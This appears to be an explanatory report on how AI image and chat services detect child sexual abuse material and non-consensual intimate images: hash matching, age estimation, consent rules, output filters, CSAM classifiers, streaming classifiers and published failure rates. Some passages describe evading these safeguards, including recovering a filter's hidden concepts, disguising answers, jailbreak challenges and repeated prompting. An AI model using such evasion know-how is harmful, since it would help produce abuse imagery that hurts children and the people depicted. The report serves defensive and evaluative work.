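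According to Ofcom, secrecy makes a matching system harder to evade, but it also prevents outside experts from examining and improving the hash function. Meta published its PDQ hash function in full. Researchers have evaded perceptual hashes in the laboratory, but Ofcom found little evidence on whether such attacks would work at scale against a real service.

Adults can also use hash matching to limit the spread of intimate pictures of themselves. StopNCII, which the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline launched in December 2021, lets them compute the hash on their own device and submit it without sending anyone the picture. Participating companies then look for copies on their services. Facebook and Instagram were the only participants when Ofcom wrote its explainer.

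None of these lists helps with a new picture. A hash describes the overall arrangement of light and dark and does not record who or what is in the picture. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two similar photographs of different hamburgers might. A newly made abuse image will therefore pass until someone finds it, confirms what it is and adds its hash. Companies use separate classifiers to look for unlisted abuse images. Matching is also useless against most nudification, because the uploaded photograph is an ordinary one that nobody would have had reason to list. A person could in principle register her holiday photographs as pictures that nobody may edit, but someone else could use a different photograph of her.

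### Abuse images uploaded to ChatGPT

OpenAI compares uploads with hashes from Thorn's library and with hashes of material that its own child safety team has flagged. It also runs Thorn's classifier on uploads to look for abuse images that are not on any list. OpenAI has seen users upload abuse images and ask ChatGPT to describe them in detail. A filter on generated pictures would not catch these requests, because ChatGPT would answer in text. Checking the uploads lets OpenAI stop them before the model answers.

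Staff review content only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse. Besides the usual ban and report to NCMEC, OpenAI's investigators send a supplemental report when they find evidence that someone is still abusing a child, so that NCMEC can give the case priority. If the user came through another company's app, OpenAI tells that company and gives it a chance to ban the user. OpenAI bans the company if the problem persists.

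NCMEC has run the CyberTipline since 1998 and takes reports through it from the public and online companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports containing 126,226 pieces of content from January to June 2026, the latest period covered in *Trust & transparency*. Both figures were about 69% higher than a year earlier, when it sent 75,027 reports containing 74,559 pieces of content.

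The increase may be partly due to more people using ChatGPT or to OpenAI getting better at detection, so abuse on the service did not necessarily grow by 69%. The same picture can also be counted several times if it turns up in different accounts, and a supplemental report counts as another report. The figures include uploads and blocked attempts, so they are not a count of pictures that ChatGPT generated. At least a few hundred reports in each period must have contained no content, because there were more reports than pieces of content.

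The national totals are even harder to interpret. In 2025, NCMEC received 21.3 million reports, of which more than 1.5 million had some connection with generative AI. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* states that Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of those, none with information investigators could act on. Detecting an illegal image does little to help the child if the company sends no information about its source. Details such as an IP address or a device identifier make a report much more useful because they help the police work out where a suspect lives.

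### Estimating whether the person is real and how old they are

A service that wants stricter rules for real people first has to decide whether a photograph shows one. Software can detect a face or body fairly easily and estimate whether the picture looks like a photograph. It cannot reliably tell whether the person exists, because image generators now produce convincing pictures of people who don't exist. OpenAI's initial rules for Sora 2, its video generator, restricted uploads that showed a "photorealistic person", which treats everyone who looks real as real. This sometimes applies the stricter rules to invented people, which does little harm.

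Appearance is a weaker guide when the picture is not photographic. When Axios uploaded a photograph of a cat, ChatGPT offered to turn it into a stained-glass window or a Renaissance portrait. A person shown in either style may still be recognisable to people who know them. The service should therefore check the original upload as well as the finished picture, and keep a record through later edits that the first image was a photograph of a real person.

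A service can look for famous people's names in the prompt and train a classifier on their faces, but it has no such reference for private people. Building a database of everyone's faces would give a company far more sensitive information than it needs to prevent abuse.

Estimating age is even harder. An age estimator is usually a neural network trained on photographs of people whose ages are known. It returns an estimated age or a probability that the person is under 18. It relies on visible features such as the face and body proportions, which change very little between a person's seventeenth and eighteenth birthdays. Lighting, make-up, a low-quality photograph or a hidden face can change the result, and the estimator may do worse on groups that were rare in its training data.

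Suppose an age estimator's estimates follow a bell curve around the true age with a standard deviation of three years. The table below shows how often it would treat a person as a minor if the company set the cutoff at an estimated age of 18 or, more cautiously, 25.

| True age | Treated as a minor, line at 18 | Treated as a minor, line at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 17 | 63% | More than 99% |
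| 20 | 25% | 95% |
| 30 | Almost 0% | 5% |

With an age threshold of 18, the system would treat more than a third of 17-year-olds as adults. Raising the threshold to 25 nearly eliminates that error, but the system would then treat almost every 20-year-old as a child. A better estimator would reduce both errors, but people just under and just over 18 would still look alike. For sexual content, the higher, more cautious threshold is clearly right.

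If a classifier detected a possible minor in an upload to Sora 2, OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to every video made from it, according to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). OpenAI did not publish the classifier's error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many 16- and 17-year-olds it treated as adults.

OpenAI takes a similar approach to the ages of its users. In *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), the company explains that it gives users the under-18 version of ChatGPT when it is unsure of their age, and that adults will be able to leave that version by proving their age. The person in a photograph usually has no chance to prove their age, because they may not know that anyone has uploaded it.

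An edit can also make an adult look much younger, which may turn an acceptable picture into one that sexualises a child. A service therefore needs to estimate age in both the upload and the result. If either estimate suggests a child, the service should apply the rules for children.

### The consent problem

A photograph does not show whether the person in it has agreed to an edit, even if the company could tell exactly who they are and how old they are. Someone who agrees to a swimwear edit has not agreed to a nude one, and may later change their mind about either. A company therefore has to rely on information from outside the picture or choose a rule that doesn't depend on consent.

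The simplest approach is to trust users, either by asking them to confirm that they have permission to use a person's likeness or by forbidding them to use it without permission. This takes honest users almost no time, and a false statement may help the company justify a ban later. But anyone willing to make an abusive picture of a classmate will also be willing to lie about having permission. OpenAI's policies for Sora prohibited unauthorised likenesses, and the company acknowledged that it needed additional information to judge some kinds of misuse.

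A company can refuse every intimate edit of a real person. The system only has to detect whether the photograph shows a real person and whether the result would be intimate. It does not have to check who uploaded the photograph or whether they are telling the truth. A mistaken age estimate also matters much less, because the system refuses these edits for adults too.

The rule would turn away some people with good reasons, such as an artist who has a model's written permission or a patient who wants to see the likely result of breast surgery. They can mostly find other ways to do this, whereas the victim of a fake usually cannot undo the harm. The lack of a clear boundary for "intimate" is a harder objection. A ban on nudity alone would still allow sexualised pictures of clothed people, while a ban that included swimwear would turn away clothing shops that use photographs of paid models.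 A company could reasonably turn those shops away from a general chatbot and offer a separate service to businesses that can document their models' consent.

The most demanding approach is to get permission from the person depicted. Sora 2 did this at its launch in September 2025 through its cameo feature, which let people opt in to the use of their likeness and control how others used it. OpenAI blocked videos of other real people, including text-generated videos of public figures. It also did not let users upload and alter existing videos.

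This opt-in system rightly protects people by default, including those who have never heard of Sora. It also gives the company a record of permission that it can check automatically for each request. But the company has to confirm that the person opting in is the person in the picture, store their likeness securely, and let them withdraw. A photograph of five friends would require permission from all five. Even a valid record does not prove free consent, because someone may opt in under threat from a partner.

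When a video featured a real person who had opted in through cameo, OpenAI still applied additional classifiers against non-consensual nudity and "racy" output. This seems sensible, since someone who agrees to appear in a friend's comic video has not agreed to appear in a sexual one.

OpenAI tested these safeguards on adversarial prompts from its testers, using videos generated by a version of the model that did not refuse requests. For nudity and sexual content that used someone's likeness, the system blocked 98.40% of the prohibited videos and allowed 97.60% of the acceptable ones.

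## Checking the output before the user sees it

An output filter examines the finished picture, so it doesn't have to predict what the image model will draw, as filters on prompts and uploaded photographs do. OpenAI uses one as the last step in ChatGPT Images 2.0, checking each generated picture against its policies before showing it to the user. OpenAI built version 2.5 on the same foundations and added safeguards. Output filters predate image generation in chatbots, and an early one is simple enough to work through by hand.

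### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Qi and colleagues built SafeGuider on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. The model's developers released it in August 2022 with a separate program called the safety checker, which examined each finished picture and replaced any it classed as sexual with a black image.

The checker relies on CLIP, a pair of neural networks from OpenAI that turn pictures and texts into embeddings of the same length. CLIP's training places a picture close to its own caption, so the embedding of a photograph of a dog lies near that of the words "a dog". A program can therefore compare a picture directly with a phrase. The checker stores the embeddings of 17 phrases, called concepts, and computes the cosine similarity between the new picture and each of them:

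cos(e, cᵢ) = (e · cᵢ) / (|e| |cᵢ|)

Here e is the embedding of the picture, cᵢ is the stored embedding of concept i, and |e| and |cᵢ| are their lengths. cos(e, cᵢ) is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each concept has its own threshold τᵢ, and the checker blocks the picture if cos(e, cᵢ) exceeds τᵢ for any i from 1 to 17.

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers and the checker had only two concepts, c₁ = (1, 2, 2) with a threshold of 0.80 and c₂ = (2, −2, 1) with a threshold of 0.70. For a picture with the embedding (2, 1, 2), the dot product with c₁ is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Both embeddings have length 3, so their cosine similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89.

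| Picture | Embedding | Similarity to c₁ | Similarity to c₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 | 0.44 | Blocked |
| B | (−2, 2, 1) | 0.44 | −0.78 | Shown |

Picture A is far below the threshold for c₂, but one match is enough for the checker to flag it. In the real checker, the embeddings have 768 numbers and the thresholds are close to 0.2, because CLIP rarely gives a picture an embedding very similar to that of any text.

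The developers published the stored numbers but not the phrases behind them. The *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, from CompVis, the Munich research group that helped create Stable Diffusion, lists the checker's purpose as identifying unsuitable images and leaves the fields for training data and test results blank. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) recovered the phrases by running likely words through CLIP and looking for embeddings that matched the stored numbers. Nearly all of the 17 phrases describe nudity, body parts or sex.

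They also found three extra phrases that describe young children. A match with one of these lowers the other thresholds by 0.01 but does not block a picture by itself. A picture with a similarity of 0.195 to a concept whose threshold is 0.200 would normally pass. If it also matched one of the three phrases, the threshold would drop to 0.190 and the checker would block it.

Rando and colleagues criticised the checker for ignoring violence and gore. The checker also could not take into account whether the picture showed a real person or what the user had uploaded, and a sexualised picture of someone in clothes could easily fall below every threshold. Anyone who downloaded the model could switch the checker off.

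### Classifiers trained on pictures

Later filters mostly learn from labelled pictures instead of a short list of phrases. The simplest still start from a CLIP embedding but take a weighted sum of its numbers, like the one for written requests. They learn the weights from thousands of sexual and ordinary pictures. Such a filter can learn to tell a swimming pool scene from pornography even though both show a lot of bare skin.

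Other filters look for parts of the body. NudeNet, an open-source detector, draws a box around each part it finds and labels it as exposed or covered. When a user asks for an edit to a photo, a company can run the detector on both the upload and the result. If a woman's chest is covered in the upload and exposed in the result, the system has undressed her, however the user worded the request.

In March 2025 Google released ShieldGemma 2, a model with about four billion parameters that reads a picture together with a written policy. Google trained it on three policies, covering sexually explicit content, violence and gore, and dangerous content. The model answers whether the picture breaks the policy, and the program turns that answer into a score:

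score = exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n))

Here y and n are the numbers that the model assigns to the answers "Yes" and "No". If y is 2 and n is 0.5, the score is 0.82.

Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) compares the model of the same name with three others on sexually explicit pictures: Gemma 3, the general Google model on which it is built; GPT-4o mini, a small general model from OpenAI; and LlavaGuard, an earlier open-weight safety model for images.

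| Model | Explicit pictures caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 89.7% | 87.6% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) | 87.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.7% | 68.3% |
| LlavaGuard (7 billion parameters) | 63.1% | 47.6% |

GPT-4o mini missed the fewest explicit pictures, but almost a third of the pictures it flagged were not explicit. That might be the better trade-off for a service that handles photographs of real people. Google wrote the policies and labelled the test pictures by them, which gives its own model an advantage over LlavaGuard, whose developers trained it on different rules.

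Newer models such as Meta's Llama Guard 4 accept several images along with the conversation, although Meta designed Llama Guard 4 mainly for chatbots that interpret images rather than generate them. OpenAI's moderation model also accepts images.

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested image filters on about 10,000 real and AI-generated pictures. The filters were less reliable on the generated ones because those differed in style, quality and layout. A company therefore needs to test its filter on pictures from its own image model, and again when that model changes.

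### Why the finished picture reveals more than the prompt

An output filter helps most when the prompt doesn't reveal what the picture will show, as with the I2P prompts, which lead image models to draw nudity without using explicit terms. A classifier that examines the picture doesn't need to interpret the prompt. It can also catch nudity the user didn't ask for, which an image model may add because similar descriptions accompanied nude pictures in its training data.

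Evading an output filter is also harder, because the user can't edit the picture before the filter sees it. Attackers can still look for kinds of pictures that the filter scores too low, such as those in an unusual drawing style, and unlimited attempts make that search easier.

A classifier given only the picture still can't distinguish a dancer's poster of herself from a stranger's poster of her.

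### Monitor models that see the picture and the request

A monitor model that accepts images can examine the finished picture alongside the request, earlier messages, any uploads and the company's policy. For an edit, it can compare the original photograph with the result. Suppose a user uploads a picture of a colleague in a suit and, after five small changes, receives one of her in underwear on a bed. An image classifier may rate the last picture as only mildly suggestive, but a monitor can trace it back to an ordinary photograph of a real person and apply a rule against sexualising such photographs.

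Text-only monitors such as gpt-oss-safeguard, from OpenAI, cannot do this.

The extra context can also mislead the monitor, because it includes any false claims by the user. One sensible arrangement is to let the monitor block more images but not overturn a block from the image classifier when the picture shows a real person or someone who may be a child. The monitor could still overturn a block on a classical nude or an anatomical drawing, where a mistake does much less harm.

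As with text, a company can save computation by using the monitor only for doubtful cases. For example, it could show pictures that score below 0.1, block those above 0.8 and send the rest to the monitor. If 6% of 100,000 pictures fall between those scores, the monitor examines 6,000. The company should still send every edited picture of a real person to the monitor, because a picture with a low nudity score can still sexualise the person.

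### Pictures that output filters judge badly

The most serious weakness of these filters is that they judge apparent age poorly. CLIP, which many image filters use, sorted faces into age groups with about 63% accuracy, according to OpenAI test results that CompVis quotes. Even a perfect score would not settle whether someone is a child, because one of the groups runs from 10 to 19. Drawings are harder to judge, because an artist can give an adult character a childlike face and body, or state that a childlike character is 25. The filter should ignore the stated age.

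Output filters can also block legitimate art and medical images. A life drawing, a breastfeeding guide and a diagram of a mastectomy all contain nudity without being sexual, so a detector designed to block nudity will block them. A model that applies a written policy can make exceptions, but it then has to judge whether a realistic nude described as a medical illustration really is one. Refusing the picture is a small loss if it shows an invented adult, and the more cautious choice if it was made from a photograph of a real person.

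Sexualised pictures without nudity are probably the hardest for a company to define. ShieldGemma 2's policy concerns explicit or graphic sexual content, so a picture of a real schoolteacher in a bikini may comply with it, even if the teacher would be horrified. Lowering the filter's threshold would block pictures of beach holidays and swimming competitions before it caught every degrading picture, so the company needs a separate rule for real people.

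### Classifiers for new abuse images

A general sexual-content filter can withhold a picture that sexualises a child, but the company also needs to know whether the picture is probably CSAM so that trained staff can review it and report the user. Hash matching can't identify a picture that an image model has just generated, so the company needs a classifier that detects new CSAM.

*Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways developers build classifiers that detect child abuse images. Some are trained on confirmed abuse images, and others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The combination avoids training on illegal material but misses abuse in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. It also misses any image that either part misses. If the nudity detector catches 90% of abuse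 images and the age estimator catches 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch only 72%.

Training a classifier on real abuse images requires help from an organisation that is legally allowed to hold them. OpenAI trained and tested its new classifier on restricted data from past cases through a partnership with NCMEC. Few companies have arrangements like this, which helps explain why François and colleagues counted fewer than five commercial classifiers that detect new CSAM.

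Thorn and Google supply most of the abuse-detection classifiers that online services say they use. Thorn markets its classifier to AI companies for checking training data, inputs and outputs. According to OpenAI, Google's Content Safety API gives each picture or video a priority for human review, so that staff first see the material most likely to be abusive. Hive, which sells content-detection software, offers a classifier that it developed with Thorn.

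According to Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the company's software turns a picture or video into embeddings, permanently deletes the original from Hive's systems, and then runs a classifier on the embeddings. The classifier returns three scores that add up to 1. In Hive's example for developers, a picture scores 0.98 for CSAM, 0.01 for pornography and 0.01 for everything else. The separate pornography score matters because a single "sexual" score would not distinguish lawful pictures of adults from CSAM.

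Deleting the images keeps Hive from building up a collection of illegal images from its customers, but it also means Hive can't look at a picture again if the customer disputes the verdict, or make new embeddings from it after an upgrade. The embeddings need at least as much protection as perceptual hashes, because they usually hold much more information. Hive is replacing its separate classifier service with one that it says also runs hash matching and is open only to enterprise customers.

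OpenAI released its own CSAM image classifier on 16 November 2026 and offers it free to organisations it has vetted. It gives a risk score and a separate signal for whether the image may be AI-generated. That signal can help investigators decide whether there may be a child to find, although an AI-generated image can also show a real child whose photograph someone altered. To qualify, an organisation needs a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST has connected the classifier to Coop, its free software for reviewing and reporting such images.

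When OpenAI's systems flag an attempt to find or make abuse material, ChatGPT now removes the conversation, suspends the user's access for 24 hours and directs them to specialist help, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, account closure and a report to the authorities.

### What the makers publish about accuracy

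Until that November, outsiders had almost no figures for comparing these classifiers. François and colleagues complained in April 2026 that a safety engineer usually couldn't find out whether a product was trained on real abuse images or combined nudity detection with age detection, let alone how often it missed AI-generated material. Some companies had given up on such classifiers because they couldn't judge how well the tools worked. The usual remedy elsewhere in AI is a model card, a short document that sets out a model's purpose, test results and known weaknesses.

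OpenAI (2026) published one with its classifier. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first for any CSAM classifier.

Detection rates in the card differ sharply by race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. At those rates, the classifier would miss 387 of every 1,000 abuse images tagged as showing Black people and between 97 and 155 of every 1,000 in the other groups. If the test images resemble those the classifier checks in use, abuse images of Black children would be about two and a half to four times as likely to escape detection.

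Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for disclosing the gap and want it to investigate the causes. They also point out that American racial categories are a poor measure of how people look. Other makers' classifiers may be better or worse, but outsiders can't tell without published results. A company that uses OpenAI's classifier could lower the threshold for every picture, which would catch more abuse in all groups but send more innocent pictures to reviewers.

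The classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. Hive accepts images and video, but its developer guide includes no accuracy figures for either.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) also reports OpenAI's estimate that, on pictures uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 pictures, 200 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200 abusive ones. The share of correct flags would rise from 20% to 38%, and reviewers would see far fewer innocent people's pictures.

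Three companies that tried the classifier early reported their own results. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first two describe what reviewers did with flagged cases and the third measures how many cases the classifier caught.

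ROOST also warns that the share of correct flags can be very different in real use, where abuse images are rarer than in a test set. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags one innocent picture in 1,000. On a test set with equal numbers of abusive and innocent pictures, 99.9% of its flags would be correct, but on a service where one picture in 100,000 is abusive, fewer than 1% would be. People therefore need to check the flags before the company accuses anyone.

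Two objections to publishing such figures are common. One is that offenders could use them to find weaknesses. François and colleagues reply that determined offenders find weaknesses anyway and that a service should not depend on a single filter. Their reply is persuasive for overall detection rates, but less so for detailed descriptions of the pictures that a classifier misses. The other objection is that no shared test exists, so the first company to publish looks bad with no others to compare it with. François and colleagues propose that a body such as NCMEC or the IWF hold a secure collection of verified images, run each company's classifier on it and return the results, without giving the company access to the images.

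OpenAI has also called for independent testing, and ROOST has begun studying how accurate these tools are. ROOST is not a neutral judge of OpenAI's card, since it distributes access to the classifier and François is its president, but the card discloses an unflattering gap, which supports ROOST's praise.

### Judging text while the model writes it

A chatbot usually shows its answer word by word. If an output filter waited for the complete answer, a user would wait ten seconds to see a 600-token answer from a model that writes 60 tokens a second. If the filter checked the answer only after the user had seen it, the user could already have read or copied a sexual story about a child.

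A streaming classifier avoids both problems by scoring the answer as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates whether the answer is harmful or about to become so, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the scores after 50, 100, 150 and 200 tokens are 0.03, 0.08, 0.35 and 0.81. The system stops the answer between tokens 150 and 200. The user has already seen the earlier tokens, so the company may want to hold back the latest 30 until the classifier has scored them. At 60 tokens a second, that delays the answer by half a second.

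The Qwen3Guard family of filters includes a version that works this way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, has published much more extensive tests of its own system, but it built that system to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system checks text, and its published results do not cover sexual content or generated images.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The constitution is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to write thousands of example requests and answers, then rewrites them in other languages and in the style of known adversarial prompts. The researchers trained one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The answer classifier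 scores each token as Claude writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would make Claude answer all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts. But the prototype would have refused 44% of ordinary conversations on Claude's website, which was too many for practical use.

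The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it automatically on 10,000 adversarial prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run Claude by 23.7%. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a single method that worked on every level. The automated result is therefore a better measure of protection against ordinary attackers than against the most persistent ones.

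Its successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), judges the answer together with the conversation that produced it. The paper reports that attackers could get around the first version by disguising the answer as well as the request, so that the text looked harmless to a classifier that read it alone.

Checking every conversation that way would take a lot of computation, so the system works in two stages. First, a probe, a very small classifier, uses the numbers that Claude computes internally while it writes. Claude has to compute these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe flags the exchange as suspicious, a larger classifier checks it and decides whether to stop the answer. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because it doesn't refuse anything itself. If the larger classifier takes half as much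 computation as Claude but runs on only 2% of conversations, it adds 1% to the total.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% |
| Human testing | About 3,000 hours, on the stricter prototype | About 1,700 hours |

Testers made about 198,000 attempts against the new system. They found one serious weakness but no single method that got full answers to all eight test questions. Anthropic organised the tests of its own product, but it offered outsiders money to break the system, which makes the result more credible than an internal test would be.

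An image service could copy the two-stage design more easily than the training method. Anthropic could have a language model invent thousands of conversations about weapons to train its filter, but a company that generated child abuse images for the same purpose would be committing a crime.

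## How well the combined checks work

An image service usually runs several checks on each request. The important measure for the people pictured is how often a harmful image gets past all of them. In September 2026, OpenAI published figures of this kind for ChatGPT Images 2.5, with a separate result for sexual content.

### The checks in ChatGPT Images 2.5

A language model first compares each request with OpenAI's policy and can refuse it. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Images 2.0, describes text classifiers at this stage. If the request passes, a monitor model checks all the text and pictures about to go to the image model, and can stop the request before any picture is made. The same monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

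If the same monitor checks both the prompt and the output and misinterprets a rule, it will probably do so both times. The second check is still useful because it examines the finished image.

To test the system, OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce pictures that break its rules on sexual content, violence, hate and other subjects. For each prompt, the image model could draw an acceptable picture anyway, the checks could block the request or the picture, or a prohibited picture could reach the user. OpenAI ran the prompts on the two image models in Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, and on Images 2.0 for comparison.

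| Prompts | Image model | Acceptable picture | Blocked | Prohibited picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| All subjects | Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| All subjects | Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Sexual content | Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Sexual content | Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Sexual content | Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

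The table estimates how often a deliberate attempt to get a rule-breaking image succeeds, if the attempt resembles the ones in the test. OpenAI chose the prompts to elicit such images, so the table does not mean that one in 90 of all ChatGPT images breaks the rules.

Blocking mattered far more for sexual prompts than for the others. Sunburst drew an acceptable picture for 90.4% of the political prompts but only 10.4% of the sexual ones, the lowest share for any subject. Perhaps an openly sexual request is hard for the model to interpret harmlessly. Some of the blocked requests might also have produced an acceptable picture if allowed. Even so, without the checks, a system like this would probably produce a prohibited picture for most sexual prompts.

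The 0.52% figure also doesn't show how well the system handles the worst abuse. OpenAI gives no separate rate for sexual pictures of real people. It groups fabricated or compromising depictions of real people with religious satire, attempts to get around the safeguards and other subjects, and Sunburst showed a prohibited picture for 1.64% of the prompts in that group. OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts came with an uploaded photograph, although editing a photograph is the easiest way to make a fake nude of a real person. It runs several evaluations on categories involving minors but doesn't include them in the results for Images 2.5.

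### One failure among 193 prompts

OpenAI didn't publish the number of sexual prompts, but it was probably 193, judging from the reported percentages. With 193 prompts, 1, 2 and 4 failures give 0.52%, 1.04% and 2.07%, and the other percentages for sexual content also correspond to whole numbers of prompts. A multiple such as 386, with 2, 4 and 8 failures, would fit equally well.

If the test used 193 prompts, Sunburst's rate comes from a single picture. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.9%. If the true rate were 2.9%, about one such test in 40 would still produce one failure or none. One mislabelled picture would change the result to 0% or 1.04%, and OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors.

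The apparent improvement over Images 2.0 is just as uncertain. The difference between one failure and four could easily be chance, and OpenAI reports no statistically significant difference in prohibited pictures shown in any category, including sexual content.

A convincing test would have to be much larger. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, OpenAI would need about 3,000 sexual prompts without a single failure, because checks that failed 0.1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of handling all 3,000 correctly. Even that test would only cover the kinds of prompt that OpenAI had thought of.

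The choice of prompts can matter as much as the number of prompts. When OpenAI tested Images 2.0 in April 2026, 27 of 3,112 attempts, or 0.87%, would have shown the user a prohibited picture. In the September test of the same product, the rate was 1.64%. The rate probably rose because the second set of prompts was harder or OpenAI graded the pictures differently, not because the safeguards got that much worse in five months. Failure rates from different companies' tests therefore can't be compared.

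### Repeated attempts

A user who fails once can try again. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the three rates for sexual content.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52% (Sunburst) | 5% | 41% | 93% |
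| 1.04% (Flare) | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 2.07% (Images 2.0) | 19% | 88% | More than 99% |

A failure rate that looks tiny for one request is therefore much less reassuring against someone who can try many times. Repetition also increases the uncertainty about Sunburst, because across the confidence interval for its failure rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would range from about 1% to about 95%.

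The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, and it can be wrong in either direction. A filter tends to give the same request the same verdict each time. If one prompt in 193 always got through and the rest never did, a user who picked one at random and sent it 100 times would still have only a 0.52% chance of getting through. Real systems are less consistent, because an image model normally draws a different picture each time, and one may score lower than the rest.

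On the other hand, users learn, and someone who changes the request after each refusal may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. Once one person finds wording that works, thousands of others can use it without any skill, and their attempts will tend to succeed or fail together. In June 2026 Mindgard, a British AI security company, reported that a harmless-looking prompt could make ChatGPT produce sexualised and graphically violent pictures, and OpenAI responded that it had acted on the findings (B2B News, *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test*, 2026).

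Account-level enforcement limits the number of attempts a user can make. Suppose a service suspends an account after five blocked requests. A user with a 0.52% chance of success per attempt would then have a total chance of about 3%. If the same person opened 20 accounts, the chance would go back up to 41%, so suspensions do little unless the company can also recognise people who return.

In describing Images 2.5, OpenAI says that it reviews conversations and suspends accounts that show a pattern of misuse, but this part concerns biological weapons. It would be useful to have a similar description of what happens to someone who tries 50 times to generate an image of a colleague undressed, because the filters' failure rate per attempt matters least for such a persistent user.

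### Whether the checks make the same mistakes

A second check helps most when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose one check misses 20% of harmful requests and another misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of harmful requests get past both. If the first check misses everything that the second one misses, 10% get past both, the same as with the second check alone.

Multiplying the miss rates of several checks gives their combined miss rate only if their errors are independent. In that case, three checks that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss one in 1,000. But checks often share a cause of error. For instance, two text classifiers may have learned from the same examples, or a request may be so indirect that neither classifier picks up its meaning.

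OpenAI published enough detail about Images 2.0 to compare the two cases. It collected all the pictures from the April test that its grader judged prohibited, based on the consensus of ten verdicts per picture. It then tested whether the prompt check would have caught the request and whether the image check would have caught the picture. It did this for the standard mode and for the thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it draws and has learned to turn harmful requests into safe pictures.

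| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited pictures drawn | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |
| Prompt check missed | 22.8% | 52.2% |
| Image check missed | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Both would miss, if errors were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Both actually missed | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Prohibited pictures that would get through, out of all drawn | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In standard mode, 27 prohibited pictures got past both checks, compared with about 20 expected if the checks' errors had been independent. The prompt check caught 77% of all prohibited pictures but only 69% of those the image check missed, so the two checks were somewhat prone to missing the same pictures. In thinking mode, 58 prohibited pictures got through, compared with 56 expected, so the errors were close to independent.

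The results in thinking mode also show that the share of harmful pictures a filter catches is a poor guide on its own. The checks missed 12.5% of the prohibited pictures in that mode, more than three times the share they missed in standard mode. Yet prohibited pictures would have reached users at about the same rate in both modes, because the model drew far fewer of them in thinking mode. Those it did draw presumably came from the least obvious requests, which would be harder for any filter to catch.

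These results are encouraging, but OpenAI measured them on a fixed list of prompts. Someone trying to get past the checks looks for requests that defeat all of them at once, so the near-independence found on that list may not hold against deliberate attempts.

### Tests by outside researchers

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an attacker adapts. They collected 6,432 prompts that produce risky pictures and sorted them into 14 categories. Two are pornographic, one explicit (nudity and sexual acts) and one borderline (suggestive poses, expressions and clothing). They then attached four filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4, first individually and then all together. They made two pictures per prompt and counted the prompt as successful if at least one risky picture got through.

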